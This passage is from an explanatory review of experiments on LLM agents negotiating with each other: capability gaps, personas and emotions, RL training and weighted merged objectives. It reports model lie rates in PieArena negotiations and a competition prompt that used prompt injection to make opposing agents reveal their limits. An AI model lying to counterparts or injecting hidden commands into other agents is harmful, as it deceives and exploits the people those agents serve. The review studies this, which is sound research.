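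The two studies also found different deal rates for o3. It was the strongest haggler in both, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level in the consumer market, while it had the highest deal rate in both roles in the tournament. The studies used different prompts, rules and opponents, so o3's ability to close nearly every deal on good terms depends on the setting.

Some weak agents also broke their own price limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost as a seller at a rate of 7.9%. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%.

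Some buyers paid more because of messages that contained nothing false. Sellers asked buyers for their budgets, and many buyers revealed them, although the prompt instructed them not to unless necessary. The sellers then aimed for that amount. Some buyers whose budgets were above the retail price paid more than retail, though none of the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3 did.

### A market with real goods

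Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared stronger and weaker models by having them trade people's actual belongings, unlike simulated markets, where nobody wants the goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each volunteer's agent had a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene once they had started.

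Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned how the runs differed only after a final survey. They then exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

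The same items were on sale in every run, so Anthropic could compare the prices they sold for under different models. In a regression on all 782 deals that adjusted for the item and the run, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). The median price was $12. One broken bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

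Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the same-item estimate for buyers, but the raw averages compare different sets of goods. If the Haiku buyers happened to buy more bicycles and the Opus buyers more paperbacks, the gap would appear even if both paid the same price for the same item.

Part of the price difference in the same-item estimates may come from searching rather than haggling. Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, and Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers or cheap sellers. The estimates are also in dollars, and converting them into shares of the surplus would require knowing the worst price each party would have accepted.

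Participants barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. But an average near 4 can hide unfairness. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, deals that were unfair to Haiku as a buyer would cancel out deals that were unfair to it as a seller.

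The ranking of whole runs avoids that problem but includes few people. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result of the Opus run and 11 preferred that of the Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The survey therefore does not establish whether people noticed.

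Some volunteers had asked for an aggressive negotiator. Their items were not significantly more or less likely to sell, and they did not pay less as buyers. As sellers, they got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for those prices. The volunteers chose their own instructions, while the models were assigned at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of models.

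All the participants worked at the company that makes both models, and they were trading cheap items with people they would see again. Some asked their agents to be nice for that reason. The size of the price gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen between strangers or companies with more at stake.

### Whether the gap grows with capability

Identifying a trend requires more than two models. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents allocated items, bargained over treaties or decided on a shared budget. The researchers measured capability with ratings from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

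More capable agents raised the joint efficiency of the outcome but also took more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Giving agents more tokens to reason with did not reliably improve their results. According to another version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, greater capability did not consistently improve results when competition was intense.

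A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines exploitation relative to a fair baseline. The baseline for items and treaties is the Nash bargaining solution. For the shared budget, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays for a common project according to how much it values the project. Under either baseline, an unequal division is not necessarily exploitation.

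The paper and the thesis disagree about treaties. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining absorbed differences in capability more stably than the other two games. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, and attributed poor results in the budget game more to coordination failures. They may differ because the paper uses a larger set of games, or because "stably" describes how much the results varied rather than how much weaker agents lost. Either way, it is too early to conclude that negotiating a treaty protects a weaker party.

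General capability ratings also measure bargaining strength imperfectly. Shah and colleagues concluded from their house negotiations that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, and only in self-play. In the consumer market, larger Qwen2.5 models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, across six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Comparisons within one model family isolate the effect of size better because the models differ in fewer other ways.

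### Business cases and business students

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the maximum joint surplus pairs of negotiators achieved in PieArena's consultant case. Pairs of students averaged 0.874. Pairs of copies of the same model averaged 0.960 for GPT-5, 0.924 for GPT-5.2, and 0.754 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhu and colleagues then added a program that made each model track the other side's preferences and plan its tactics every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 0.860, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.800 to 0.903, and GPT-5 barely changed. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students. Some of the weaker models' difficulty therefore came from failing to keep track of the negotiation, a problem a user can fix without switching to a better model.

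For cross-play, Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the expected share depends on the difference between two skill scores. Leaving aside the effects of role and speaking order,

expected share of party 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill₁ − skill₂)).

Two agents with equal skill each get 50% of the surplus. An agent whose skill is 0.4 higher than its opponent's gets 60%, and one whose skill is 0.8 higher gets 69%. GPT-5 clearly led when the parties bargained only over a price. When they bargained over several issues, the estimates for the leading models overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

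GPT-5 negotiated a property sale with business students at the end of a negotiation course, and took an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 successful negotiations. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the 60.3% includes any advantage the case gives buyers. Negotiations between students don't show how large that advantage is, because they used a different case.

In a hiring case with seven issues, Zhu and colleagues assigned roles at random and trained the students in this kind of negotiation just beforehand. The students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). This was the fairer of the two tests, and it gives no evidence that GPT-5 takes more than trained people do.

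PieArena also tracks lying. Across its cases, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Some models lied far more when price was the only issue. The rate for a version of o4-mini was 46.8% in those negotiations and 6.4% in negotiations over several issues. Price negotiations are mostly about costs and rival offers, and claims about these are hard to check.

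Models that lied more than their opponents took more of the surplus. The association is statistically significant but looks small, although Zhu and colleagues call it strong. They estimate that a one-unit gap in lie rates goes with 3.23 extra percentage points of surplus. If the rate runs from 0 to 1, a one-unit gap is the difference between an agent that always lies and one that never does. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 was 0.286, which corresponds to less than one percentage point of surplus.

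This is also only a correlation across models. A model that lies more may bargain harder in other ways, and nobody tested whether opponents would have conceded without the lies. The lie rates are evidence about how honest the models are, but only weak evidence about how readily their opponents believe lies.

### Opponents that refuse to move

Even a simple agent can exploit another. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine language-model agents divide items the parties valued differently, and added simpler programs as opponents. They treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game and looked for its equilibria, in which no user could do better by switching agents. The amount a user could gain by switching is called regret.

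OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and also achieved the best combination of total welfare and fairness. The Gemini and Claude models were consistently weak against a rigid strategy called Tough. Holding out doesn't require a model of the other side, so their weakness looks more like accepting poor offers than being outwitted. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced the obvious mistakes.

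The agents in this experiment are from an earlier generation, so the ranking of companies may have changed. The result still shows why a tournament among language models can understate how exploitable they are. If all the entrants tend to compromise, the tournament doesn't show how they would fare against an opponent that won't.

### Training an agent to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two small models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, to bargain better. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then had the models negotiate against GPT-4.1 and trained them with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward.

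Imitation training made the agents bargain harder. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus as a seller rose from 32.5% to 60.6% against GPT-4.1, and from 24.8% to 64.8% against o3-mini, which played no part in the training. Reinforcement learning then brought shares back to about their levels before imitation training.

With the tougher style, the larger model closed so many fewer deals that both sides ended up with less. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it originally closed 97.3% of its deals and took 39.4% of the surplus in them, or about 38% of the surplus available, while GPT-4.1 got about 59%. After imitation, it closed only 49.3%. Its average share was at most 68% in any price range, so it collected at most 34% of the available surplus, and GPT-4.1 collected less than 25%. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate to 99.0% and the share to 40.2%.

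On items without a surplus, the rate at which the smaller model sold to o3-mini at a loss fell from 4.0% to 0.25% after imitation and rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward. An agent earned its share of the surplus when it closed a profitable deal, and zero when it either walked away or accepted a loss, so it had little reason to refuse bad deals.

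The explanation fits the losing deals better than it fits the shares. As a buyer against GPT-4.1, the smaller model took 40.8% of the surplus after imitation and closed about 70% of its deals, which yields 28.5% overall. After reinforcement learning, it took 20.4%, so even closing every deal would have earned it less of the surplus reward than before. An agent that successfully maximised that reward would not have changed in this way. The reward also included up to 1.5 points for well-formed actions and consistent offers, compared with 1 for the surplus, and these points may have mattered more during training.

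Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters extracted more than twice as much surplus as much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It kept its advantage against stronger opponents it had not faced in training. The two studies used different models, opponents and rewards, so comparing them does not show which of these caused the different results.

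### A larger surplus and a smaller share

A stronger agent could be good for its opponent if it enlarges the surplus enough. The self-play results show that strong models find more surplus with each other, and Zhang and colleagues found higher joint efficiency as capability rose. But what a weaker agent receives is its share multiplied by the total. If it would get half of a total T against an equal, it gains from facing a stronger agent, with a total of T′, only when

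its share > T / (2T′).

When agents bargain only over price, a stronger agent can increase the total surplus only by closing more deals. DeepSeek-V3's share of the surplus as a seller fell from 51.5% against itself to 38.2% against o3. Even if o3 had bought every item, DeepSeek-V3 would have earned more against o3 than against itself only if it had reached a deal in fewer than about 74% of its negotiations with a copy of itself. No model's average deal rate as a seller was below 91.7%, so DeepSeek-V3, the weaker agent, almost certainly earned less against o3.

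Both sides have more room to gain when they bargain over several issues. The table shows possible outcomes if Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained with GPT-5 in the PieArena consultant case. The joint surplus in the mixed pairs is an assumption, either halfway between the two models' self-play results or equal to the higher one.

| Pair | Joint surplus | GPT-5's share | GPT-5 receives | Gemini 2.5 Flash receives |
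|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | – | – | 0.377 |
| Mixed, halfway | 0.857 | 50% | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Mixed, halfway | 0.857 | 60% | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| Mixed, equal to GPT-5's | 0.960 | 60% | 0.576 | 0.384 |
| Mixed, equal to GPT-5's | 0.960 | 70% | 0.672 | 0.288 |

In the third row, the joint surplus is 14% larger than in the first, but Gemini 2.5 Flash receives 9% less. Both descriptions of the stronger agent are correct in this case, because it enlarges the surplus and takes more than the increase. If the mixed pair finds as much surplus as two copies of GPT-5, the weaker agent ends up slightly better off than before when GPT-5 takes 60%, and much worse off when GPT-5 takes 70%.

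Enlarging the surplus and taking a larger share of it are also separate skills. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models in multi-issue bargaining against other models, but that two copies of it created less joint surplus than pairs of students did. A weaker agent that bargains with such a model may get a smaller share without a larger total to compensate.

A stronger agent that finds more surplus may also leave its opponent no better off if they take longer to agree. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average and the least capable took 2.75. Across all models, agents found 95.4% of the surplus before the discount for delay but kept only 66.2% after it.

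Project Deal probably involved both effects. Opus agents made more deals, and if the agents respected their users' limits, each extra deal also benefited the person on the other side. On any given item, though, that person did better against a Haiku agent than against an Opus agent.

All of these comparisons use what the weaker agent would get from an equal opponent as the baseline. A party that can deal only with a stronger agent should instead compare the result with its disagreement point, what it gets if there is no deal. Even a small share of the surplus is then a gain. But a stronger agent can sometimes push a weaker one past its reservation price, leaving it worse off than with no deal. This happened to GPT-4.1 in more than one in ten of its negotiations with o3 over items that offered no surplus.

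## How personas, emotions and instructions move the division

An agent's share of the surplus also depends on how its prompt tells it to behave. Researchers have changed prompts in three ways, sometimes calling all three framing. For example, a model may be selling the bicycle for at least $225 to a buyer who will pay at most $235. Rewording describes the same game differently, such as by calling a failed negotiation a "lost sale" instead of "no deal". A persona gives the model a character or mood, such as stubborn or cheerful. A new goal gives it a different aim, such as valuing the buyer's money as much as its own.

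Strictly speaking, only rewording is framing, because it leaves every payoff unchanged. A player who cares only about payoffs should ignore it. A new goal gives the agent a different task. For example, if a seller's goal counts the buyer's dollars as much as its own, the gain is $10 at any price between $225 and $235, so selling for $226 is not a mistake. Personas fall in between, because a word like "competitive" can describe a tone of voice or an objective, and the model has to infer which.

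### Rewording the same game

The clearest tests of rewording come from tasks other than bargaining. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the same outcomes described as either gains or losses. The models could also open cards with further information, but the wording still swayed the choice in 10 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. It made little difference in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. All six models answered without reasoning first, and the paper cites another study that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

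*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports on two social dilemmas, games in which the choice that is best for each player is bad for the group. The researchers gave the models a pre-filled default answer. How strongly this default influenced the models' answers depended more on the wording of the line that presented it than on the model. The influence was weak when the line allowed the models to use the default and strong when the line read like an instruction.

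*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a common fund as a story about a community project, with the same rules. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens in both versions, but with OpenAI's o1-mini the proportion of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. That is a large fall for a change that left the payoffs the same. The paper nevertheless concludes that the new wording did not significantly alter the core behaviour, and o1-mini did remain much less cooperative than Llama.

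*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) questions whether persona results in the dictator game are robust. It argues that many studies overlook the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, and don't check whether slight rewording changes the results. The closest evidence from bargaining is the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, in which nine of ten models offered less after reading that they already owned 493 rupees. If incidental details can change offers, they can also distort comparisons between personas.

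### Assigned characters

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities, a high and a low version of each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They described each personality with a short list of words. The agents divided either $100 or ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. They alternated offers for up to six rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Because the second player makes the last offer, it should get $99 of the $100 if both players are self-interested.

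In the money game, theory predicts that the low-agreeableness agent will get $1 when it moves first and $99 when it moves second, because the second mover makes the last offer. Counting only completed deals, it took an average of $67 from the high-agreeableness agent when it moved first and $59 when it moved second. The personalities therefore mattered more than the right to make the last offer, and the agent even got less from the stronger position. Spite or a sense of fairness may have weakened that position. In 64 of the 130 games over goods that reached the last round, an agent refused the final offer and got nothing.

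The agents with low agreeableness or low openness got the most per deal in the money game, but they most often failed to reach a deal. The agents that failed least had the highest average payoffs when failures counted as zero. The low-agreeableness agent never reached a deal with a copy of itself.

Its advantage over the high-agreeableness agent mostly disappeared in the game over goods. One player valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, and the other valued them in reverse. Splitting every good equally gives each player $30, while giving each player all of its favourite good and splitting the bananas equally gives each $40. The high-agreeableness agent did best through trades of this kind. Players also reached agreement more often, 89.0% of the time compared with 64.3% in the money game.

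Noh and Chang told every agent to maximise its profit, but their description of high agreeableness also included "yields under conflict" and "defers". An agent given this description was therefore partly following an instruction when it made concessions. The experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo could act out such a description while bargaining, and that the description sometimes outweighed the instruction to maximise profit.

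In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) used a price game like that of Bianchi and colleagues. The seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer will pay at most 60. Six models from 2024 played 1,737 rounds with seven personas, including a control with no assigned character. The shares in the table are calculated from the average prices.

| Persona | Average price as seller | Seller's share (%) | Average price as buyer | Buyer's share (%) |
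|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 80 | 46.4 | 68 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 75 | 47.0 | 65 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 58 | 49.0 | 55 |
| None | 47.5 | 38 | 51.0 | 45 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 38 | 46.7 | 66 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 19 | 52.4 | 38 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 18 | 52.3 | 38 |

Begging helped buyers but not sellers. The competitive and cunning personas did well in both roles, and their toughness did not lead to fewer deals. Only 4% of the competitive sellers' rounds ended in a draw, compared with 9% for sellers without a persona. The altruistic persona was meant to sacrifice its own gains if necessary, so its low share again reflects a new goal as much as a way of speaking.

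### Why a tougher agent can earn less

Whether toughness pays depends on how many deals it destroys, and therefore on the opponents. Suppose agents bargain over a surplus of $100 and are either tough or accommodating. A tough agent gets $65 from an accommodating one and closes 80% of those deals, but it never reaches a deal with another tough agent. Two accommodating agents get $50 each and close 90% of their deals. The average earnings per negotiation are then:

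| Agent | Against an accommodating opponent | Against a tough opponent | When half the opponents are tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | $52 | $0 | $26 |
| Accommodating | $45 | $28 | $36.50 |

The tough agent gets $65 in every deal it closes, and the accommodating agent never gets more than $50. But toughness raises average earnings only if more than 80% of opponents are accommodating.

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, found an extreme version of this problem with emotions. They assigned a buyer and a seller one of five emotions, or none, and had them haggle over 350 consumer products. Each of five models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bargained against a copy of itself. The last column of the table multiplies the deal rate by the discount, so a failed negotiation counts as no saving.

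| Buyer's emotion | Deals closed (%) | Discount from retail price in those deals (%) | Average saving per negotiation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| None | 15.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Surprise | 13.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Sadness | 6.4 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Fear | 3.5 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The deal rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so no deal was possible. Happy buyers therefore closed up to 58% of the possible deals. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts but saved about a fifth as much per negotiation as happy buyers. Happy buyers also got larger discounts and saved more per negotiation than buyers without an emotion.

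Sellers cut prices fastest for angry buyers, almost three times as fast per round as for happy buyers, but angry buyers rejected the seller's terms in 87% of negotiations and got almost no discount in the few deals they closed. The figure for price cuts is less reliable than it looks because Luca and colleagues divide the average cut in dollars by a single average price of about $1.5 million, so the most expensive items dominate the result.

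The instruction that accompanied anger told the agent to "resist aggressive discount requests", which is strange advice for a buyer. That wording does not explain the failures, because the label "anger" by itself gave nearly the same deal rates. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment on human negotiators in which anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. A person who uses anger as a tactic can still accept a good offer. The models seem to have applied the anger to their decisions as well as their conversation, rejecting prices well within the larger budget.

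### Prompts from a competition

The researchers in these experiments wrote the personas themselves and tended to choose strong ones. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues instead recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), and let them test and revise their drafts before submitting them. Each prompt was given to a GPT-4o-mini agent, which negotiated against the agents using every other prompt over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in total.

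GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The table shows the fitted difference between prompts rated 0 and 100 in the lease and job negotiations, where agents could create value by conceding on some issues in exchange for gains on others. An agent typically earned about 1,800 points in a deal.

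| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | From about 57% to 73% | Not significant |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +259 | Not significant |
| Agent's own points, deals only | −61 | +41 |
| Joint points, deals only | Not significant | −11 |

Warm agents gave up about 3% of their points in each deal but closed more deals, so they earned more overall and created more joint value. Dominant agents claimed about 2% more per deal and slightly reduced the joint value.

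This seems to contradict the results of Jeon and colleagues, whose cooperative and altruistic agents did badly. But at most 6% of the rounds in their game ended without a deal, compared with about a third of the negotiations in the competition, so a friendly agent in their game had almost no failures to prevent. The two studies also used different kinds of prompts. An agent can be warm without being altruistic, and one competition prompt scored 95 for warmth but also 85 for dominance.

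In the negotiations over the chair, where price was the only issue, warmth again raised the deal rate. Neither warmth nor dominance had a statistically significant effect on how much value the agent claimed, with or without failed negotiations included. The abstract reports that warm agents claimed less per deal and dominant agents more, but it omits that the regressions establish this only for negotiations over several issues.

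Ratings of warmth and dominance together account for less than 1% of the variation in every outcome, and their effects are statistically significant mainly because there were so many negotiations. Participants wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have given better advice. One prompt that scored 0 on both scales was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which states a goal rather than describing a cold personality.

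The most successful prompts gave the agent a procedure to follow. The prompt with the best combined results told the agent to analyse its role, priorities, price limits and opponent before negotiating, and to keep the analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. The prompt that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

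### Selfishness and altruism as instructions

With some personas, researchers tell the model directly whose payoff matters. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open-weight models personas at five levels of the "dark factor", a psychological measure of how readily people pursue their own interests at others' expense. At the lowest level, they told the model to put fairness and cooperation before personal gain, and at the highest, to pursue its own interests ruthlessly.

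As proposers in an ultimatum game over 40 euros, the models could offer either half or 8 euros. The share of models that offered half fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. As responders, the models were offered only 8 euros and accepted about 80% of the time at every level, though their written reasons changed with the level. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts changed what the responders said without changing their motives.

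Flat acceptance is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a selfish responder should accept to get the 8 euros and an altruistic one should accept so that the proposer keeps 32. Only a responder who wants to punish unfairness should refuse. A better test would pay the responder 10 euros for refusing. A selfish responder should then refuse, while an altruistic one should still accept.

The comparison with people also has problems. Across all levels, the models made the fair offer 49% of the time and people made it 81% of the time. Ferraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are more selfish by default. But the 49% is an average over five levels assigned equally often, and it would be higher if more agents had the lowest level. The paper also describes human responders who score high on the dark factor inconsistently, in one place as more willing to accept an unfair offer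 and in another as more likely to reject it. In the working-paper version, Ferraz and colleagues (2025) report large differences between models, some of which hardly varied their behaviour.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares persona prompts with activation steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. To steer a model, researchers find a pattern in its activations that goes with a trait, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model is producing its answer.

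The experimenters had Llama 3.3 70B respond to offers out of 100 tokens. Without intervention, it began to accept at about 30. With an altruistic persona, it began to accept at 10. When it was shown worked examples, its threshold ranged from about 10 to 40, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance. Steering with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations let the experimenters aim for thresholds between 30 and 60, though the effect levelled off at the extremes.

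Steering had a clearer advantage over persona prompts when the model chose between a certain payment and a gamble. Telling the model that it was "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while calling it "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble for very small rewards. Steering changed its choices more gradually. In the ultimatum game, worked examples in the prompt were about as effective as steering, so the experiment does not show that prompts can change bargaining behaviour only abruptly.

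It is also unclear whether the classifier measured altruism. The experimenters labelled every accepted offer as high altruism and every rejected one as low altruism, but a purely self-interested responder would accept every positive offer. The classifier may instead have found a pattern for accepting offers. Even so, the experiment shows that an acceptance threshold can move by tens of tokens while the payoffs and wording stay the same.

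### Why aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal

In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, volunteers who asked for an aggressive negotiator did not get significantly better results once Anthropic accounted for their asking prices. The market differed from the persona experiments in several ways that could explain this.

Agents in Project Deal could look for another buyer or seller if the other side demanded too much, which limits how much an agent can gain by bargaining hard. Persona experiments usually lock two agents into one negotiation. The prompts probably also differed in strength. In Project Deal, a volunteer's request for hard bargaining was one preference among others from an interview, while Luca and colleagues told their agents to show the assigned emotion throughout the conversation.

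The models in Project Deal were also newer than nearly all those in the persona experiments. Newer models may be harder to prompt into exaggerating a persona, but no study has tested the same personas on both generations. Among the 2024 models that Jeon and colleagues tested, personas changed a seller's price by an estimated amount more than twice as large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4 Turbo, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

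Anthropic's adjustment for asking prices may have removed part of the effect of aggressive selling, since opening high is one of an aggressive seller's main tactics. Before the adjustment, aggressive sellers got an extra $6 per item. This may reflect tougher haggling, ambitious owners or better goods, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

The conflict is smaller between Project Deal and the competition. In both, the instructions came from many different people, and in the competition's price negotiations dominance had no significant effect on the value claimed either. The large effects come from personas that researchers wrote themselves, such as "competitive" and "altruistic". Ordinary requests to be tough may therefore have little effect, while extreme personas have a large one. Testing this would require randomly assigning mild and extreme instructions to agents selling the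 same items.

### What counts as a model's own tendency

In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the average price ranged from 43.6 to 56.0 depending on the seller's persona, and from 40.1 to 55.1 depending on the seller's model. A short character description therefore affected the price almost as much as the choice among six models from four companies. Someone who saw only the prices could easily mistake a seller with an altruistic persona for a weak model.

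Even without a persona, a model's offer shows only how it behaves under that particular prompt, not its natural behaviour. The prompt still describes the game, gives the model a role and usually sets a goal. Noh and Chang's prompt for the money game, for example, included a sample turn in which a player demands $75 of the $100.

A claim about a model's own tendency needs results from many prompts that describe the same payoffs and goal in different words. If a model offers between 35% and 45% under all of them, 40% describes its behaviour reasonably well. If its offers range from 10% to 60%, the average describes its behaviour poorly, and a 10-point difference from another model may come from the wording. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend similar checks for personas, because the same assigned trait may produce different behaviour in different models.

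The direction of an effect seems more dependable than its size. In all five models that Luca and colleagues tested, angry buyers almost never reached a deal and happy buyers reached the most. Predicting that a model told to be angry will close fewer deals is therefore safer than predicting the share it will take.

When a model gives away most of the surplus because its prompt says to put others first, the division shows that the model can follow the instruction. The same is true when a model told to maximise its profit takes nearly everything. In both cases, whoever wrote the prompt chose much of the division before the bargaining began, so the result is little evidence of what the model would do if the prompt left the goal open.

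## From a share of surplus to a weight in a merged objective

Suppose that two AI systems with different goals agree to merge. If u₁ and u₂ are their utilities, the merged system chooses the actions that maximise

w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is party 1's bargaining weight. Bargaining experiments produce shares of a surplus, not values of w. To convert a share into a weight, one has to know how each party's utility depends on what it receives, and what units each utility is in.

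### Why the objective is a weighted sum

One argument for this form starts from efficiency. Draw every policy the merged system could follow as a point on a graph, with party 1's expected utility on one axis and party 2's on the other. If the system can also pick between two policies at random, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the reachable points form a shape without dents. Through any point on the upper-right edge of such a shape runs a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. All points on that line have the same weighted sum, for weights that depend on the line's slope, and no reachable point has a higher one. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for a machine that makes a sequence of decisions on behalf of two parties. A policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the parties'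 expected utilities for some weights of zero or more. (With a weight of zero, the policy may still waste gains for the party that doesn't count.)

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum differently. He assumed that each individual maximises expected utility, that judgements about the group's welfare also follow expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. His subject was ethics, but *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) treats the result as one about how a collective of rational agents makes decisions, which is closer to a merger.

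Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Take an outcome X that gives something to each party, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads, both parties get their part of X. Tails, both get nothing.
- Heads, party 1 gets its part and party 2 gets nothing. Tails, party 2 gets its part and party 1 gets nothing.

Each party has an even chance of getting its own part either way, so both are indifferent, and the merged system must be too. If the merged system assigns zero to the outcome in which both get nothing, it must value X at the sum of its values for party 1's part alone and party 2's part alone. When only one party is affected, the merged system must rank lotteries as that party does, so the value it assigns to that party's part is proportional to the party's utility for it. The two constants of proportionality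 are the weights.

One can reject the assumptions. If there is a single indivisible good and the weights are equal, a weighted sum assigns the same value to giving the good to party 1 as to tossing a coin for it. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to give up part of expected utility theory for the group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list this among the known objections.

Neither argument determines w. Harsanyi allows in one note that other considerations may influence the relative weights, and adds in another that ruling out negative weights takes one more assumption. A machine that serves only party 1 is efficient, as Critch points out, but party 2 would be unlikely to agree to build it. Once w is fixed, the disagreement point doesn't affect which policy scores highest, because subtracting a constant from u₁ or u₂ shifts every policy's score equally. It matters when the parties choose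 w, because each will refuse a weight that leaves it worse off than no merger.

### When the parties have different beliefs

The coin-toss proof relies on both parties agreeing that the chances are even. Two AI systems with different training may disagree about probabilities as well as goals, and Critch shows that a fixed weight w is inefficient when they do.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the robot puts a fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on Alice's utility and the rest on Bob's, it halves the cake, and each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks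 green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this policy.

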